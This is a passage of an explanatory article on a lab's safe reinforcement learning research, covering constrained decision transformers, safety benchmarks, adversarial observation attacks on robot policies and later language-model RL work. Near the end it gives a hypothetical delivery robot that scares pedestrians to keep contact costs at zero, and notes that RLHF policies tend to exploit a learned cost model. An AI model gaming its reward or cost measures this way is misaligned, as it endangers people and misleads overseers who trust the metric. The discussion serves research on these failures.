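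The lab also proposed conservative density estimation for learning from fixed, sparse datasets. The method discourages a policy from reaching states and taking actions that the data hardly cover.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) avoids estimating the new policy's cost. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. At each step, CDT's network receives the recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned and the cost still to be incurred. During training, both numbers come from the rest of the recorded run, and the network learns to predict the action the robot took.

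When the policy is in use, the operator supplies the two starting numbers, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. If the first step has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next inputs are 78 and 9. The network then chooses an action typical of recorded runs that had about that much reward and cost still to come.

The operator can easily request an impossible combination of reward and cost. Suppose the best recorded run with a cost of 10 or less earned a reward of 60 at a cost of 8. A request for a reward of 80 at a cost of 10 matches nothing in the data, and the network might meet the reward target by breaking the cost limit. To prevent this, CDT adds relabelled copies of recorded runs to the training data. In this example, it copies the run that earned 60, adds 20 to the remaining reward and 2 to the remaining cost at every step, and leaves the actions unchanged. The network learns to respond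 to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour recorded in the data.

The first tests covered five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run between boundaries or around a circle. Reward is on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best, and a normalised cost above 1 means that the policy broke the limit. The averages were:

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost |
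|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input added | 86.37 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.04 | 0.39 |

Relabelling halves the cost and lowers reward by about two points, so it seems well worth using. Four established offline methods, two of them designed for safety, averaged costs between 1.20 and 2.96. Besides CDT, only imitation of safe runs stayed within the limit in all five tasks. CDT earned more reward than imitation in every task, but about half of its average lead comes from one drone task, where it scored 64 and imitation scored 33.

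CDT's other advantage is that the operator can change the limit after training, whereas most earlier methods would need retraining for each new limit. When Liu and colleagues varied the requested cost, the actual cost followed it and stayed below it, then levelled off once the request went beyond anything in the data. However, CDT has no theoretical safety guarantee, and it needs to receive the reward and cost of every step while it runs, so a real robot would need sensors that reliably detect its own violations.

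The lab has also trained policies with adjustable limits by trial and error. Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization, which Yihang Yao and colleagues published in 2023, trains a policy under a few cost limits and gives it the limit as an input, so that it can later handle limits it wasn't trained on. Real robots tend to have several constraints at once, such as limits on speed and collisions, and an update that helps with one may make another worse. The group's gradient-shaping method adjusts each constraint's update before combining them, so that redundant or conflicting constraints disrupt training less.

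### A wider benchmark

The lab soon followed those five tasks with a much larger test. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced three software packages. FSRL contains fast versions of safe RL algorithms, including CVPO, that learn by trial and error. The team trained these under many cost limits and recorded the results, which became DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 runs across 38 tasks. OSRL contains the offline algorithms that learn from those recordings.

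The tasks come from three suites of simulators, with 21 from SafetyGymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. DSRL also has filters that can deliberately make the data worse by thinning out the recordings, removing the best safe runs, or relabeling some dangerous runs as safe and rewarding. These filters are useful because the original data are unusually good. The data come from policies carefully trained at every level of risk, which would rarely be true of real recordings.

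CDT did less well here than in its first tests. These are the averages over all 38 tasks, with reward now on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Suite | CDT reward | CDT cost | Safe-only imitation reward | Safe-only imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

CDT's average cost was over the limit in two of the three suites, both across all 38 tasks and across the 23 representative tasks in Liu and colleagues' main results, where its averages were 1.01, 1.08 and 0.59. CDT kept within the limit in 21 of the 38 tasks, compared with 31 for imitation of safe runs. Liu and colleagues write that CDT generally earns higher rewards while maintaining safety. It does earn more, but their description is generous because some of that reward comes from policies that break the limit.

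The five original tasks turned out to favour CDT. All five are in BulletSafetyGym, and CDT kept within the limit in all of them again, but it broke the limit in the suite's other three tasks. It also failed in all eight SafetyGymnasium tasks that involve reaching goals or buttons. Liu and colleagues say that CDT struggles with complex tasks with a lot of randomness. This is probably because a recorded run can stay within the limit when its obstacles happen to be out of the way, and copying its actions won't reproduce that luck.

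Unreliable cost estimates can make a policy unsafe or ineffective. One of the older methods, CPQ, incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost in a task where a car must reach buttons. In MetaDrive, its average cost was almost zero, but so was its reward.

Even a score below 1 doesn't mean that a policy stayed within every limit. Each score is an average over three limits, which are 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive and twice as high in SafetyGymnasium. In MetaDrive, for example, a policy with a cost of 15 at each limit would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, an average of about 0.88. It would count as safe in the benchmark, although it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

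### How CDT compares now

CDT no longer leads on DSRL, but researchers elsewhere now use the benchmark to test CDT's successors. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that CDT is wrong to treat reward and cost alike. Its network learns to match a target for each, although the cost limit is only a maximum. With a limit of 10, CDT learns mainly from the few runs with a cost of about 10, even though a run with a cost of 3 would be just as acceptable.

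Their method, B2R, discards every recorded run that breaks the limit and shifts the remaining-cost numbers of the others so that they all start at the limit. The run with a total cost of 3 now starts with a remaining cost of 10, and its numbers stay 7 higher throughout. The network can then use every safe run as an example of what to do under that limit. B2R also changes how the network represents the order of events in a run.

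B2R stayed within the limit in 35 of the 38 tasks, with average costs of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.62 in the three suites. Su and colleagues compare it with CDT results that match the lab's own, so a poor reimplementation of CDT can't explain the improvement. B2R earned less reward than CDT in SafetyGymnasium (0.42 against 0.54) and slightly less in BulletSafetyGym, but much more in MetaDrive (0.72 against 0.42). Its three failures were all in circle tasks, where CDT also failed. B2R's main drawback is that it is normally trained for a single limit, so it lacks much of CDT's flexibility, although Su and colleagues also report a preliminary version that handles several limits.

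Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the adjustable limit in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Under some assumptions, they prove a bound on the gap between what the operator requests and what a CDT-style policy delivers. The bound grows as the requested combination of reward and cost becomes rarer in the data. This is awkward because operators usually want a high reward at a low cost, a combination the data often lack.

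RCDT, the method Bai and colleagues propose, gives more weight to recorded runs that combine high reward with low cost. It also adds a cost penalty whose weight adjusts during training, as in the Lagrangian method. They tested a single trained policy on DSRL under several limits, and it gave better trade-offs between reward and cost than the methods they compared it with. The penalty makes RCDT depend on cost estimates, which CDT had avoided, but it supplements imitation of the recorded actions and does not have to enforce the limit alone.

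## Safety under changed conditions, and later work on language models

A policy can stay within its cost limit throughout training but exceed it once deployed, because the sensors are noisier, the brakes respond later or the traffic differs from the simulator's. The group's survey of the field, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), separates robustness, safety and generalisability. *Robustness* means performing well even when something differs from what was expected. *Safety* means keeping cost within its limit, and *generalisability* means coping with environments that training did not include. A self-driving car, for example, should cope with a corrupted camera image, avoid crashing while it learns, and drive well in a new city or season.

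Robust RL usually plans for the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{U\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi,U)$$

Here $U$ is whatever is uncertain, such as the observed state, the action the motors carry out, the reward or the way the world responds. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possibilities the designer allows for, and $J$ is the expected total reward. The drawback is that the policy can be too cautious. If $\mathcal{F}$ includes icy roads, the car will drive as if on ice even in summer. A *distributionally robust* policy is optimized for the worst-case probability of ice within some range, so it tends to be less conservative.

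This formula has no cost in it, and most research on robust RL has asked only how much reward a disturbance can take away.

### Tempting policies

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked instead how much cost a disturbance can add. Their argument uses the idea of a *tempting policy*, which earns more reward than the best safe policy. A tempting policy must break the cost limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best safe one. Safe RL matters only in tasks that have tempting policies, because in other tasks ordinary RL will find a safe policy on its own.

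In such tasks the best safe policy uses its whole cost limit, for the same reason that the delivery robot did best by mixing fast and slow days. If a safe policy has cost to spare, following a tempting policy on a small share of runs raises the average reward and still keeps the average cost within the limit. (The proof assumes that the robot can switch between policies like this, and it concerns the average over many runs.)

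The best safe policy therefore has no margin for error. Suppose an attacker slightly falsifies what the robot observes, without changing the world itself, and this raises the robot's reward. The reward is now higher than the best safe policy can achieve, so by definition the robot's cost is over the limit. This is an unusual kind of attack because raising reward is the normal aim of RL, and an operator who monitors only reward would think that the robot was doing better than usual.

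At each step, the attack looks for the false observation $\tilde s$, within a small range $B(s)$ around the true state $s$, that leads the policy to the most rewarding action:

$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]$$

As in CVPO, $Q_r$ estimates future reward, but here it is evaluated at the true state. The attacker follows the gradient of this estimate through the policy network, so the attacker needs access to that network. A second attack replaces $Q_r$ with the cost estimate $Q_c$ and raises cost directly.

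### What small errors did to safe robots

Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" with a Lagrangian version of PPO and a cost limit of 5. The first tests of CDT later used the same kinds of tasks. In the Run tasks, robots incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. The attack could shift each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives averages under the attack that raises reward. The policies in its last two columns were trained against the attack that raises cost.

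| Task | Reward | Cost | Reward under attack | Cost under attack | Reward after adversarial training | Cost under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.16 | 625 | 184 | 506 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0 | 359 | 79 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 | 270 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 | 310 | 11.2 |
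| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 81 | 122 | 9.0 |

In Car-Run, reward rose by 11% while cost rose from almost zero to 184. Each run lasts 200 steps, so the car was probably over its speed limit for most of the run.

The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because the undisturbed policies stayed below their cost limit. In Car-Run, the average cost was 0.16 against a limit of 5. A car just below the speed limit incurs no cost, but a small error in its observations can put it just above the speed limit at every step. The reward figures fit this explanation, since a faster car receives more reward.

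The attack lowered reward in two of the six tasks, which made it easier to notice. In Drone-Circle, reward fell by 83%. The attack relies on reward estimates for the undisturbed policy, which probably become unreliable once the drone is somewhere it wouldn't normally go.

Few robots will face an attacker with access to their networks, so the results for random errors of the same size may matter more in practice. Random errors pushed the average cost over the limit in four of the six tasks, to 17 in Car-Run and 30 in Car-Circle. An attack designed to minimise reward left the cost in Car-Run at zero because it slowed the car down. A robustness test borrowed from ordinary RL could therefore miss the problem.

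CVPO, the lab's own alternative to the Lagrangian method, has the same weakness. Without an attack, its cost was 0.02 in both car tasks. The attack that raises reward increased its cost to 14 in Car-Run and 52 in Car-Circle, and the attack that raises cost increased it to 23 and 98. CVPO did much better than PPO in Car-Run, but it was still far over the limit.

### Training against the attack

The defence is adversarial training, in which the robot practises with falsified observations. The resulting costs count towards its limit, so the Lagrangian method penalises them. The attack starts weak and grows stronger during training, because a strong attack at the start could stop the robot from learning the task at all.

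In principle, training against the attack that raises cost is enough, because a policy that stays within the limit under the most harmful permitted disturbance will stay within it under every other one. In practice, the attack relies on estimates and doesn't always find the most harmful disturbance. After this training, cost under the reward-raising attack was still above 5 in every task except Car-Run. Training against the reward-raising attack worked better, but the resulting policies stayed within the limit under both attacks in only three tasks. That is still a large improvement on costs of 80 or more.

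Adversarial training also reduced reward in undisturbed conditions, by 10% in Car-Run, from 447 to 270 in Car-Circle, and by more than half in Drone-Circle. Some of this loss comes from keeping a safety margin, since a robot that might misjudge its position has to stay further from the boundary. Liu and colleagues warn that the training could be costly on real robots and unstable in more complex tasks.

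A milder defence, common in ordinary robust RL, trains the policy to act the same way even when its observations are slightly wrong. It preserved reward well in Car-Circle, but its cost under attack was still 94. A policy that responds smoothly to errors can still operate too close to the safety limit.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra cost from a single false observation:

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

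$L$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, ε is the size of the error, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and $C_m$ is the largest possible cost of one step. The bound supports two sensible design rules, making the policy smooth and keeping it away from states where one bad action causes harm, but it is too loose to certify that a policy is safe. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, an error that changes the action probabilities by at most 10% gives a bound of about 40 when $C_m$ is 1, which is eight times the cost limit.

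### Misleading correlations and gradual training

Sensor errors are small, but a policy can also fail because it learned the wrong lesson from correct observations. Traffic is usually heavy by day and light at night. A car might learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road and drive too fast on a busy evening. *Seeing is not Believing*, a 2023 paper by Wenhao Ding, Zhao and others, addresses such spurious correlations in three steps:

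1. Take a recorded state and replace one part of it with the value from another recording, such as putting a night sky over heavy traffic.
2. Use a learned causal model, which represents which parts of the state and action affect which outcomes, to predict the next state and reward.
3. Train the policy on these altered experiences together with the original ones.

Brightness no longer predicts traffic in the altered data, so the policy is less likely to rely on it. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested in eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks, but it depends on the causal model, which must predict outcomes for combinations that nobody recorded.

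A curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves towards hard ones, is another way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar conditions. The group's 2022 method, GRADIENT, creates the intermediate tasks using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. Suppose a robot can reach targets 1 metre away and has to learn to reach targets 9 metres away. Halfway through training, GRADIENT would place all the targets at about 5 metres, whereas simply mixing the two tasks would place half at 1 metre and half at 9. The method can also measure the distance between tasks by how differently the robot performs in them, which is useful because one extra metre may matter much more if there is a wall in the way. In simulated movement and manipulation tasks, policies trained with GRADIENT learned faster and reached higher final performance than those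 trained with other curricula.

Other projects from the group deal with more specific changes:

- Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game has the policy move first and anticipate the adversary's response, while restraining the adversary from making the task impossible.
- Delay-aware RL gives the policy a record of the commands it has sent that have not yet taken effect.
- Wasserstein data augmentation, the method in *Interpolation for Robust Learning*, creates new training examples by interpolating between existing groups of data.
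- Prompt-based adaptation shows a trained policy a short piece of a demonstration, from which it can work out a new task without retraining.
- TAIL adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to a large pretrained model for each new task and leaves the original network unchanged.

### From robots to language models

The last two projects borrow techniques from language modelling, and several of the lab's doctoral students now work on language models directly. Zhepeng Cen says he is interested in the problems of applying RL to large foundation models and autonomous systems. Haohong Lin works on RL for reasoning in foundation models, with applications in driving and robotics. The lab's site lists Yihang Yao under safe RL and robot learning, but he now describes his focus as language-model reasoning and RL.

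Most of this work concerns capability. For example, *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines why RL greatly improves some language models and barely helps others. In the paper's setup, the model writes several answers to each question and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

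Cen and colleagues derive how much one training step improves the model. The improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, where α is the share of correct answers, so the model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time. The improvement also depends on how far learning from one answer carries over to other questions. Both factors depend on how the model behaves before RL begins. Their method, BRIDGE, is meant to improve this behavior by editing the worked solutions the model first learns to imitate.

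BRIDGE treats a problem as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. For example, a problem might ask for the total number of animals on a farm that has 3 barns with 4 cows in each, and twice as many hens as cows. The usual solution calculates 12 cows, then 24 hens, then 36 animals. BRIDGE might insert an attempt to calculate the total too early, then a note that the number of hens is missing, then a return to the cows. This teaches the model to explore and to correct itself. BRIDGE also inserts passages that gather the known facts before a calculation or split the calculation into smaller steps. The model learns from the edited solutions before the usual RL.

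These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of artificial reasoning problems:

| Model and test | Ordinary solutions, before RL | After RL | BRIDGE, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, iGSM | 40.2 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 91.4 |
| Llama 1B, iGSM | 29.6 | 31.0 | 40.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, PromptBench | 13.6 | 37.8 | 2.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama 1B, PromptBench | 12.6 | 27.8 | 6.0 | 47.6 |

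On PromptBench, BRIDGE made the models worse before RL but much better afterwards. Accuracy before RL is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will gain from it. On iGSM problems harder than those used in training, the Qwen model scored 83.0% with BRIDGE and 36.4% without it.

The models are very small, though, and both tests use problems built from a known network of quantities, which makes it easy to insert the right detours. The results may not carry over to less structured problems. The paper's only comment on safety is that someone could misuse the method to inject harmful behaviour.

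*Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with Salesforce, addresses a shortage of questions for this kind of training. The system filters ordinary web documents and assigns each one a subject and up to three types of reader. A language model then writes questions with short answers for those readers, and the system discards questions that have wrong answers or reveal their answers. This produced 1.2 million questions. RL on a sample of 150,000 raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 47.6 to 52.1, compared with 48.7 for the best method that continued training on the documents. Scores improved most in mathematics and hardly at all in coding.

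Cen and colleagues report that RL needed up to 100 times fewer tokens (pieces of text) for the same performance. But they count the tokens in the source documents, not the text the model generates during RL, and they describe the extra computation needed to grade answers as a bottleneck. The reported saving is therefore in data, and any saving in computation is probably much smaller.

*Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on preparing models for RL. Other projects are closer to the lab's older concerns, robustness and safety. One trains models to reason consistently when the wording of a question changes. *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe before responding.

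### Who writes the cost function?

Safe RL starts from a cost function that someone has already written. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in their survey, where they take human preferences as given and leave human-centred design to the outlook section. Much research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, addresses cases where nobody can write such a function.

The difference matters even for a delivery robot. Suppose its cost function counts contacts with pedestrians, and the robot learns that people jump out of the way if it drives straight at them. Contacts fall to zero and deliveries go up. This policy stays within the cost limit, so it is not a tempting policy. It may well be the best safe policy, in which case a better algorithm would only find it sooner.

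One response is to learn the cost from people. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper by Josef Dai and others at Peking University, did this when applying constrained RL to a language model. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of judgements trained a reward model and the second a cost model, and the Lagrangian method adjusted the balance between them. After three rounds of training, the language model was both more helpful and less harmful. Nobody had to define harm in a formula, but the cost model is a neural network that can be wrong, and a policy trained to maximise reward will tend to find harmful answers that the cost model rates as harmless.

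Zhao also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a stricter approach with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks mathematically that the system meets the specification in that model. For the delivery robot, the verifier might have to prove that the chance of injuring anyone is below one in a million per day. Such a proof would give much stronger assurance than an average cost measured over test runs. The written specification would also let people inspect and dispute the definition of safety before the robot goes out.

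But someone still has to write the specification, and the proof is only as good as the world model. Andrew Dickson made the second objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that we lack accurate enough models and data for the most serious threats, such as those involving biology. The objection seems right for an AI system that can act almost anywhere, but it has less force for a robot in a warehouse, where engineers can measure most of what matters and keep people out of the way.
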